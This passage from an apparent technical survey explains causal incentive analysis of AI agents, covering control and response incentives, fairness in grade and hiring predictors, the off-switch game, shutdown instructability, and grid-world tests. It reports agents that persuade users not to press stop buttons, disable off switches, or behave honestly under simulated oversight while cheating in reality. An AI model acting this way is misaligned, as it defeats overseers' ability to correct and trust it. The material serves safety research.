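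The calculation depends on the figure of 0.35, which is for a combination that never occurs on the platform. A diagram with no arrow from opinion to clicks, and with direct click rates of 0.40 and 0.70 for the posts, would match every log the platform keeps and every experiment that assigns posts at random, but it would show no incentive to control opinion. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams in the 2021 paper to argue that the arrows must be fully causal, since two diagrams can predict the same outcome for every policy but imply different incentives. To tell the two recommender models apart, someone would have to change opinion separately from the posts.

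### The test and its proof

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. X may itself be the utility node. The test doesn't require forming the minimal reduction first, because the reduction removes only information links, and a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it and so contains none.

The soundness proof in the 2021 paper starts from a graph with no directed path from the decision D through X to utility. In such a graph, either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to any utility node, because if both paths existed, they could be joined to form the missing one.

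In the first case, there is no path from D to X. If we fix the values ε of all the background variables, nothing is left to chance. If we then change the decision to d and recalculate every other variable from its parents, following the arrows, only variables downstream of D can change. X is not downstream of D, so X_d(ε) = X(ε). Setting X to the value it already had changes nothing else, so U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε).

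In the other case, no path leads from X to utility. With ε fixed as before, forcing X to take any value x can change only variables downstream of X, and no utility node is among them. Hence U_x(ε) = U(ε) for every x, including x = X_d(ε), so again U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε).

The two utilities are thus equal for every setting of the background variables, so their averages are also equal, whatever the agent has observed. The definition of an instrumental control incentive requires these averages to differ for some observation and decision, and therefore there is no such incentive on X.

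The argument does not assume that the agent's policy is optimal. If the path is missing, even a half-trained recommender gains nothing by influencing opinion. The guarantee holds whenever the graph is correct, however competent the agent is, so it is stronger than a prediction about what a clever agent will do.

To prove completeness, we again need to show that whenever the path exists, some model has the incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, that 0 passes down the path and utility falls to 0. This construction is much simpler than the one for value of information because the agent does not have to work anything out.

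In the five-node recommender diagram, only the clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. The posts affect neither the user's original opinions nor the algorithm's model of them, so the test excludes both. Both still have value of control, which does not depend on whether the agent can influence a variable.

The instrumental control incentive has been described as a refinement of value of control, which is correct for graphs. If a path runs from the decision through X to utility, the part after X contains no information link, so it remains in the minimal reduction and the graph also admits value of control for X. But a particular model can have the incentive while its value of control is zero, as in the running example. The table compares the two measures, using the click rates of 0.6 and 0.2 for the topic example and a recommender that sees the profile and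 the label.

| Example | Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of posts | User's opinion | 0 | Yes |
| Tone of posts | Clicks | 0.30 | Yes |
| Topic of posts | User's original interest | 0.08 | No |
| Topic of posts | Profile | 0.08 | No |
| Topic of posts | Advertising label | 0 | No |

### How the definition changed

The framework's first paper, in 2019, had only one notion of this kind, which Everitt and colleagues called an *intervention incentive* and defined as positive value of control. If a variable X lay downstream of the decision, they read the incentive as a sign that the agent might pursue X as an instrumental goal. Otherwise, they wrote, the agent could do nothing about X, provided the model was accurate. An analyst therefore had to check separately whether the agent could influence each variable.

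The 2019 definition gives an awkward result in one of the paper's own applications, a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. People read the system's answers and act on them. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and bring the bankruptcy about. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proposed choosing between two modes by coin toss. In one, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. In the other, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on whether it was correct. The unread answer cannot affect the world, but its reward still depends on the state of the world. By the 2019 definition, the system therefore still has an intervention incentive on that state, and the paper has to add that the system no longer has a way to act on this incentive.

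Carey and colleagues replaced this definition in 2020 with the *control incentive*, which excludes events that an agent cannot bring about, such as the immediate resignation of a chess program's opponent. Their example is a lecturer who wants good test results. Preventing students from falling ill would be useful if the lecturer could control any variable that affects results. But the lecturer's only decision is whether to put the lecture online, which affects attendance but not illness, so there is a control incentive only on attendance. The new definition also removes the difficulty with the question-answering system, because neither of Armstrong's modes has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward.

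The 2021 paper kept this definition and its graphical test but renamed it the instrumental control incentive, because controlling X is a means of gaining utility. It also kept value of control as a separate concept under its older name, and the term "intervention incentive" dropped out of use. Separating the two was sensible because value of control describes what an agent would do with a new power, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether its existing influence matters.

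### Strength, direction and merit

The graph shows only whether an agent could gain from controlling a variable, not how much. If we add numbers, we can calculate the natural indirect effect, but its size depends on the starting point. Starting from provocative posts, moving opinion from polarised to neutral loses 0.35 clicks. Starting from calm posts, moving opinion from neutral to polarised gains only 0.05. We also can't divide the recommender's clicks into a part due to opinion and a part due to content. Switching from provocative to calm posts loses 0.35 clicks through opinion alone and 0.25 through content alone, but the whole switch loses only 0.30, because provocative posts and polarised opinions reinforce each other. Everitt and colleagues say in their post that how to quantify an agent's degree of influence is still an open question.

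The definition also uses "≠" rather than ">", so it doesn't specify a direction. Suppose provocative posts with a polarised opinion brought only 0.38 clicks instead of 0.70, which would make calm posts optimal, at 0.40. If the copy of the decision that acts through opinion switched to "provocative", clicks would rise to 0.45, so the recommender would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinion. It would gain from polarising users if it could do so without showing them provocative posts. But it has no other way to polarise them, and the posts lose more clicks than the polarised opinion gains, so its optimal policy leaves opinion alone. Whether an agent chooses its action for the sake of an effect is a question about intention, which needs a further definition.

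Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive to control a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose provocative posts both anger users and polarise them, and clicks depend on users' anger but not on their opinions. The recommender then has an instrumental control incentive on anger but not on opinion. The posts it shows to anger users also polarise them.

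The definition of an instrumental control incentive does not distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence. The recommender has such an incentive on clicks, and without it there would be no reason to expect suitable posts. The calorie system has one on the user's fitness, as the user wants. A lecturer with an incentive to raise attendance might give better lectures or refuse to put any of them online, and the graph is the same in both cases.

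## Which changes an agent responds to: unfair predictions and shutdown commands

Control incentives concern how an agent's decision affects the world. Principals often also care about what influences that decision. For example, a university does not want an applicant's race to change the grade its software predicts, while a robot's owner wants a shutdown command to change what the robot does next.

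Everitt and colleagues defined a notion for this in 2021. A policy *responds* to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision. In symbols, there is a value x and a setting ε of the background variables for which

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).

A variable X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to some intervention on X. The intervention comes after the agent has chosen its policy, so the agent cannot switch to a better policy for the changed world. It applies the policy it already has to whatever it observes.

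When the recommender that chooses between sport and music sees a profile that is right for 80% of users, its only optimal policy is to follow it. If we turned a sport fan with a correct profile into a music fan, the profile would change to "music" and the recommender would show music posts. The user's interest therefore has a response incentive, although the recommender never observes it. The advertising label from the earlier example has no response incentive, because the recommender can ignore it without loss.

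A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction, the graph without information links from nonrequisite observations, has a directed path from X to the decision. Some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision, changing X cannot change those observations, so this policy does not respond to X. If there is such a path, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which useful information travels along it and every optimal policy has to act on that information.

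In his thesis, Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, which matters when records duplicate each other. If the recommender sees both the profile and an exact copy, one optimal policy uses only the profile and another uses only the copy, so neither record has a response incentive by itself. The pair does, because every optimal policy depends on at least one of them.

### Race, high school and predicted grades

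The university's grade predictor shows how a response incentive differs from value of information. The predictor sees each applicant's high school and gender. Its full diagram also includes race, which affects where an applicant goes to high school.

Suppose that students from one school average 70 at university and students from another average 60, so an accurate predictor gives applicants from the first school 70 and those from the second 60. Learning an applicant's race would not improve these predictions, because race affects the grade only through the school, which the predictor already sees. Race therefore has no value of information. It still has a response incentive, because changing an applicant's race can change the prediction. If an applicant from the first school would have attended the second had their race been different, their prediction would then have been 60 instead of 70.

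If the university removes the predictor's access to high school, both answers reverse. The predictor's only input is then gender, which has no bearing on grades in this diagram, so it can do no better than give everyone the same prediction. There is no longer a path from race to the decision, but race would now be a useful input because it carries information about the school.

| Predictor observes | Response incentive on race | Value of information for race |
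|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | Admitted | Ruled out |
| Gender only | Ruled out | Admitted |

Everitt and colleagues recommend this removal as the most important change to the design. It makes predictions less accurate, since the predictor loses its only useful input. The system would also still benefit from information about race, so if someone later adds an input that correlates with race, such as a home address, an optimal predictor will use it. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest checking value of information early in the design.

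### Counterfactual fairness

The response incentive has an exact counterpart in the study of fair algorithms. Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is *counterfactually fair* if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, would not have changed the decision. For a policy π, a person with attribute a and observations pa, and any other attribute a′, the condition is

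Pr_π(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = Pr_π(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d. Everitt and colleagues prove that in a model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive.

Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a policy can be counterfactually unfair only if the attribute lies upstream of the decision. In the grade predictor's original diagram, both race and gender are upstream, gender because the predictor observes it. The newer theorem shows that some optimal policy ignores gender, so the pursuit of accuracy does not force the predictor to treat men and women differently. For race, such a policy may not exist, and with the grades of 70 and 60 none does, so training the predictor better would not reduce the problem with race.

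Like the nested potential response, the condition compares settings that can never occur together, so we cannot tell from data alone whether it holds for real applicants. It also counts every route from the attribute to the decision as unfair. Many people would accept gender affecting a hiring decision through the applicant's choice of degree, but not directly.

### Unfairness that training introduces

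A response incentive does not show whether the predictor copies a disparity from its training data or adds one. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) studied the second possibility in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*. They take the absolute gap between two groups' average predictions and subtract the absolute gap between the groups' average outcomes in the training data. If the result is positive, the predictor has introduced unfairness, which they call *introduced total variation*.

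In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is whether an applicant studied maths or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of men and 20% of women studied maths. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so men pass 50.6% of the time and women 49.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. If the model's score depends only on how many of its yes-or-no predictions are correct, it scores best by predicting that every maths graduate passes and every statistics graduate fails. It then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points.

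Using squared error as the loss function removes this problem. The best prediction is then the average outcome given the model's inputs, which is 0.51 for maths and 0.49 for statistics, so the gap returns to 1.2 points.

But even squared error can introduce a gap where none existed. In a second example, a model uses an initial music test to predict who will pass a final one. Half of each gender has high aptitude. The final test is unbiased, with pass rates of 95% for high-aptitude people and 5% for low-aptitude people of both genders. All high-aptitude men pass the initial test, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude people of either gender, 5% pass it. These rates give the following best predictions.

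| Initial test | Model does not see gender | Model sees gender: men | Model sees gender: women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |
| Average prediction, men | 0.52 | 0.50 | |
| Average prediction, women | 0.48 | | 0.50 |

Men and women pass the final test equally often, but the model without gender as an input favours men by four points. It cannot distinguish a woman who failed the initial test because it was unfair to her from a man who lacks aptitude. Adding the applicant's gender as an input closes the gap.

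Ashurst and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With squared error and similar losses, an optimal predictor can introduce a gap only if it does not see the sensitive attribute and the graph admits value of information for that attribute. Withholding gender to keep a model fair can therefore make it unfair when the outcomes in the training data are fair.

The remedy lowers the score of women who passed the initial test from 0.905 to 0.903, and Ashurst and colleagues accept that these women may think this unfair. If an employer uses a cut-off score to accept or reject applicants, the gap can return. The remedy also does not give counterfactual fairness. Gender affects the initial test, so gender has a response incentive whether or not it is a direct input to the model. With these inputs, only a model that gives everyone the same score would be counterfactually fair. An organisation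 has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before it can decide whether gender should be an input.

Measuring only the overall gap between groups can also miss unfairness along a particular path. Suppose people reviewing résumés value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of maths graduates are men and 80% of statistics graduates are women, a model trained to predict the reviewers' scores from the degree alone will give maths 5.6 and statistics 4.4. With equal numbers of each degree, the overall gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72. But all of that gap now runs through the degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' scores. An auditor who regarded degree as a legitimate criterion would pass this model, even though it penalises statistics because most of its graduates are women.

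Ashurst and colleagues tested how often introduced gaps arise by drawing random six-variable models whose graphs allowed such gaps. When the predictor earned credit only for exact answers, 20% of 1,000 models had a gap of more than one percentage point. So did 16% of another 1,000 models that met the stricter condition for losses like squared error. The models were artificial, so these percentages don't estimate how often such gaps arise in real hiring systems.

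### Responding is not obeying

The principal wants an AI system to respond to a shutdown command, and Everitt and colleagues note that a response incentive on the shutdown button may be desirable. But the definition requires only that the decision change with the command, so a robot that does the opposite of every order to run or stop still responds. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, they acknowledge that the graph shows only whether an agent has an incentive to respond at all, and they leave the question of when it responds appropriately to further work.

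A robot that obeys a shutdown command may still have reason to interfere with the command. Suppose the recommender with the provocative posts has a "stop" button that always works. A user who presses it sees no more posts and clicks on nothing. If 30% of users press the button, the recommender expects 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49 clicks per post it would otherwise have shown. If a reassuring message reduces that share to 10%, the recommender expects 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. The more reliable the button is, the more clicks the recommender gains by persuading people not to press it. The command lies on a path from the recommender's decision to clicks, so the recommender can have an instrumental control incentive on it.

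### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether a machine could have a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone. They modelled a robot that wants what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first sets the value of the action and only the human learns it.

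Suppose the action is worth +10 or −12 to the human, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 on average. If the robot waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human permits the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −12. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average. The robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good, and that information is worth 5.

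A human who makes the wrong choice with probability q permits a good action with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.5 × 12 × q = 5 − 11q.

Waiting is better than switching off as long as q is below 5/11, or about 45%. When q is 50%, the human's choice is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth −0.5, halfway between acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning. The robot gains nothing by exposing itself to a shutdown that is unrelated to the merits of its action.

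The robot gains less by waiting as it becomes surer of its own judgement. Let p be the probability it assigns to the action being good. The table shows the value of each choice, with switching off always worth 0.

| Robot's confidence p | Act at once | Wait for a faultless human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 0.90 | 7.8 | 9 | 7.98 |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 8.49 |
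| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the human never errs, the advantage of waiting over acting is 12 × (1 − p), which falls to zero when the robot is certain. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot prefers to act at once when its confidence p exceeds about 92%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

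Sometimes the robot would be right to override the human. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can be confident and wrong. If it puts the chance that the action is good at 95% when it is really 50%, it acts at once, and the human loses 1 on average. Waiting for the human, who errs 10% of the time, would have gained 3.9. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) make this objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider approach that includes the game. In this approach, a machine learns a person's values while serving them. A machine that starts from mistaken assumptions about those values may ignore the instructions that would correct it.

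Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a more forgiving model of human error, in which people seldom get important choices wrong. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over its best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to permit the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss the robot would expect from being overruled if the human's choices were unrelated to the action's value.

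In the simulations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. If a designer makes it more uncertain than that, it becomes more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

The model also makes the human the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the action's value by itself without losing any utility, it would get 5, which is more than the 3.9 it gets from waiting for a human who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it might then disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. The robot's reason to keep the switch also depends on having the human's utility as its goal. A recommender rewarded for clicks has no such reason to keep its stop button, since a user who presses it only takes clicks away.

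### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt instead start from behaviour, asking what an agent has to do, whatever its objective, for a human to be safe with it. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that a user does not ask it to stop, and if the user does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

In their model, which Carey's thesis calls a *shutdown game*, the agent makes a first decision D₁. The human then issues an instruction H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. The agent makes a second decision D₂ and then either shuts down (S = 0) or does not, and the human receives utility U. The diagram contains the path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. Separating D₂ from S lets the model represent an agent that tries to shut down but fails because its first decision created other programs that keep running. A policy is *beneficial*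 if the human's expected utility is at least 0, the neutral level.

Carey and Everitt then define three conditions. The agent is *obedient* if it always shuts down when someone intervenes to request it, written P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off with the agent shut down. The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and its behavior keeps the human vigilant.

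Any such agent is beneficial. When the human's information shows that shutdown would be better, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutdown. So on average the human does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

Each condition prevents a different failure. An agent that is not obedient ignores the shutdown request, and one that undermines vigilance keeps the human from making it. Without caution, an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a power network so thoroughly that the human would end up 8 below neutral by shutting it down, but only 5 below by letting it run. A vigilant human then has no reason to request shutdown, despite being worse off than neutral.

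This model does not require the human to be rational in general, so it assumes less than the off-switch game, which requires a faultless human. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant, though they get little use from the agent. To be vigilant with fewer requests, a person needs to know more about what the agent will do. But vigilance has to hold with probability one, and no real overseer meets that standard. Vigilance also depends on the particular agent and person, so a chatbot that is safe with an expert may not be safe with a child.

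An alternative is an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*, and together with caution it also guarantees that the agent is beneficial. The human then doesn't need to supervise the agent constantly, but the agent has to work out what the human wants.

A shutdown-aligned chatbot can still manipulate and disobey its users. Suppose half of a chatbot's users gain 1 if the conversation continues and half lose 1, while stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys users without influencing their judgement gives them 0.5 on average. So does one that confuses users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. This second chatbot is shutdown aligned because it always stops when it should. But if users came to care only about being obeyed, gaining 1 if it obeyed and losing 1 if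 it did not, it would give them −1, and they would be better off having it shut down.

Carey and Everitt take this test from Alex Turner and use it to define human control. An agent is *non-obstructive* if the human would do at least as well with it running as with it shut down, even if the human's values changed and their behaviour changed to match. They prove that an agent passes the test for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant.

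| Property of the agent | What the human must do | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience alone | Nothing | Shutdown on request, but no benefit |
| Obedience and keeping the human vigilant | Request shutdown whenever needed | The human does at least as well as with shutdown, even if their values change while they stay vigilant |
| Shutdown instructability (the above plus caution) | Request shutdown whenever needed | Expected utility of at least 0 as well |
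| Shutdown alignment and caution | Nothing, but the agent must know when shutdown is better | Expected utility of at least 0, but not if the human's values change |

All these guarantees concern averages. Carey's abstract describes the result as a guarantee that the system will not harm its overseer, but the theorem is weaker than that, because a policy with a positive average can still do badly in particular cases. The definitions also allow manipulation unrelated to shutdown. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and if the net effect were good, a vigilant human would have no reason to shut it down.

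### Building an agent that meets the conditions

One long-standing proposal, *utility indifference*, compensates the agent with extra reward when someone shuts it down. If the recommender received 0.70 clicks' worth of reward for each post that a stop command prevented, it would expect 0.70 per post whether or not users pressed the button, so it would gain nothing from the reassuring message. But it would also have no reason to make sure the button works or that users know what it does. Carey and Everitt show that several assumptions must hold for this method to produce an agent that obeys in the situations that actually arise. One is that an agent indifferent to the instruction will leave the human vigilant. A later variant, *causal indifference*, makes the agent prepare for both instructions, so it avoids creating programs that would keep running after it is shut down, but it needs the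 same assumption about vigilance.

Carey and Everitt also propose maximising the agent's reward subject to the three conditions. This works by definition, if any policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that would have much less need for a shutdown button. They acknowledge this circularity and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. How closely these would approximate vigilance and caution is an open question, and the theorem doesn't cover policies that only come close to meeting the conditions.

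*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition than shutdown instructability, requiring only that the agent eventually reach a shutdown state. It acknowledges that such an agent might resist for a while or influence the decision to shut it down, both of which shutdown instructability rules out. It also states that the general problem of building agents that accept correction is still open.

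### When the learning algorithm ignores the override

So far the agent has maximised its objective, but agents that learn by trial and error sometimes fail to do so when someone overrides their actions. Engineers can sometimes use this failure. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns to act as if interruptions did not happen, while another algorithm, Sarsa, does not.

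Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this to any situation in which the action that takes place may differ from the one the agent's policy selects, for example because a supervisor steps in or a motor is damaged. They treated the rule that modifies actions as a variable and asked whether the learned policy responds to it. An agent can respond by changing its surroundings, for example by disabling an off switch, or by shaping its own policy to pass inspection.

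Whether an agent learns to account for a supervisor's overrides depends on how its algorithm estimates the future. Q-learning values each action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so later overrides never enter the estimate. Sarsa uses the next action instead, which can mean either the action the policy selected or the action that took place. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the selected action and ends up ignoring overrides, as Q-learning does. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that took place, so it anticipates later overrides but not an override of its current action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, take every override into account.

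Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
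| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm mishandles either a supervisor's interruption or the agent's own drunkenness. An algorithm that ignores modified actions does not distinguish between them.

A third environment tested oversight by simulation. The agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation. In reality, it gets a reward of 2 for doing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, it gets 0 for honesty and 1 for cheating. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation, and if the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat in both places and got caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there. The evolution strategy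 learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Virtual Sarsa learns from its own current policy, as Sarsa does, but still ignores overrides. This refutes the suggestion, from an earlier study of these grid worlds, that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it can learn from a policy other than its own, as Q-learning does. The convergence proofs cover only algorithms that store a separate value for every situation and action, and they assume that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

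Langlois and Everitt had drawn an information link from the modification to the policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redrew the diagram to make clear that the agent's decisions cannot depend on the result of the modification. Carey and Everitt's 2023 conditions require more than indifference to being overridden, because an indifferent agent will not disable its off switch but will not repair a broken one either. More recent experiments have directly tested how language models respond to shutdown.

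## How an agent's incentives come to oppose its principal's wishes

So far, the only utility in the running example has been clicks. The system's designers, who are its principal, also care how the posts affect users. Suppose a user's welfare is 0.6 if their opinion stays neutral and 0.2 if it becomes polarised, and the principal's utility is clicks plus welfare. These numbers, like the click rates, are invented.

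| | Clicks | Welfare | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Provocative posts | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The principal prefers calm posts, but a recommender that maximises clicks shows provocative ones. Compared with showing calm posts, this raises clicks by 0.30 and lowers the principal's welfare by 0.10. No arrow in the causal diagram leads from welfare to clicks, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on welfare and would gain nothing from lowering it, though this doesn't settle whether it intends the loss.

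The conflict also depends on how much the principal cares about welfare. If welfare has weight w relative to clicks, the principal values calm posts at 0.40 + 0.6w and provocative posts at 0.70 + 0.2w, and so prefers calm posts only if w is above 0.75. A principal who gave welfare half the weight of clicks would, like the agent, prefer provocative posts.

### Five premises

It is tempting to go straight from "the objective rewards this" to "the system will do this, and we will regret it". The full argument needs five premises:

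1. Training optimises the agent for a measured utility.
2. Some variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to that utility.
3. The change in this variable that raises the measured utility lowers the principal's utility.
4. The agent can find a policy that brings the change about.
5. Nothing else in the objective outweighs the gain.

All five hold for the recommender. It maximises clicks, and opinion lies on a path from posts to clicks. When the posts are provocative, a shift in opinion from neutral to polarised raises clicks from 0.35 to 0.70 and lowers the principal's total from 0.95 to 0.90. The recommender has only two kinds of post to try, and only clicks count towards its objective.

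The graph supports only premise 2. The analyst assumed premise 1 when adding the utility node, so the node isn't evidence for that premise. The graph also doesn't show whether an effect is good or bad for the principal, how hard a policy is to find, or how large any gain is.

Checking premise 1 requires finding out whether the developers used clicks to update the system or only reported them. The premise fails for a recommender trained to copy a human editor's choices, even if the company logs every click. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and *deontological* if it scores actions, as imitation does. The copying recommender might still polarise people because the editor did, but extra clicks would give it no reason to do so more often.

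Whether premise 2 holds depends on the system's design and its users. Suppose each user sees one post and never returns, and opinions change only after the user has clicked or moved on. The post may still polarise the user, but too late to affect any click the recommender receives. There is then no path from posts through opinion to clicks, so the recommender gains nothing from influencing the user's opinion.

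Premise 3 fails whenever the principal welcomes the influence. Suppose careful posts satisfy 80% of users and sloppy posts 40%, and that satisfied users click with probability 0.6 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.3. Careful posts then bring an average of 0.54 clicks per user and sloppy posts 0.42. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on satisfaction, and the graph has the same shape as the one with opinion, but a principal who wants satisfied users does not object to this influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. Drivers who heed the warning do not crash, so the system falsifies its own predictions, as intended.

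Clicks go up in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from click logs. Someone has to measure the principal's utility separately and find out which causal path leads to the damage. If provocative posts lowered welfare through their content, whatever the user's opinion, then the principal's utility from provocative posts would be 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 with a neutral opinion and 0.90 with a polarised one. Premise 3 would then fail for opinion, although the recommender's choice would still lower the principal's utility by 0.10.

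Premise 4 is about ability, and the evidence for it has to come from tests of the trained system. With two kinds of post, any learner that tries both will find the better one. But a real platform has a huge number of posts, and if opinions shift over months, a learner may never connect a click in June with a post from March. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick the behaviour up more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. The causal graph shows only whether an incentive is present.

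Premise 5 depends on the size of every term in the objective. It fails if the designers subtract more than 0.30 for each provocative post, or if they add welfare itself to the reward. But adding a poor measure of welfare may not be enough. If a survey picks up only half of the effect on welfare, the recommender compares 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 for calm posts with 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 for provocative ones, and still chooses provocative posts. The survey must capture more than three quarters of the effect to change the choice.

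### Employees and contracts

Economists studied incomplete measures of this kind long before anyone trained a recommender. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several duties, some easier to measure than others. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

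In their model, the agent divides effort t among the tasks at a private cost C(t), and the principal receives a benefit B(t). The principal may not be able to observe this benefit, only noisy signals x = μ(t) + ε, and pays a wage αᵀx + β. The agent then chooses t to maximise

αᵀμ(t) − C(t).

The best contract sets the pay rates α to maximise the joint surplus,

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

given that the agent will respond in this way. The last term is the cost of making the agent bear risk, where r is the agent's aversion to risk and Σ the covariance of the noise.

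If the cost depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. If pupils' curiosity doesn't affect x, no pay rate can reward it, and a bonus for test scores reduces the attention it gets. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when one task can be measured well and the agent responds strongly to pay. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure.

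The recommender's position resembles the teacher's, with clicks as the test score and welfare as curiosity. But a fixed wage does not carry over, because a teacher on a fixed wage still has reasons to teach, such as professional pride or affection for the pupils, while a recommender with a constant reward has no reason to prefer any post to another, so every policy is optimal. In the economic model, the agent has its own interests, represented by the cost C, and the contract works with or against them. If those interests matched the principal's exactly, so that B = −C, the best contract would contain no incentive pay. An AI agent, by contrast, has only the interests its designer gives it, so any conflict with the principal comes from those interests.

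Other remedies in the paper apply more easily to AI systems. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong incentives in the first job cannot draw effort away from the second. They also treat restrictions as a substitute for rewards, since an employer who cannot measure a task can forbid the activities that compete with it. A platform could likewise restrict the click-maximiser to posts that a separate process has accepted.

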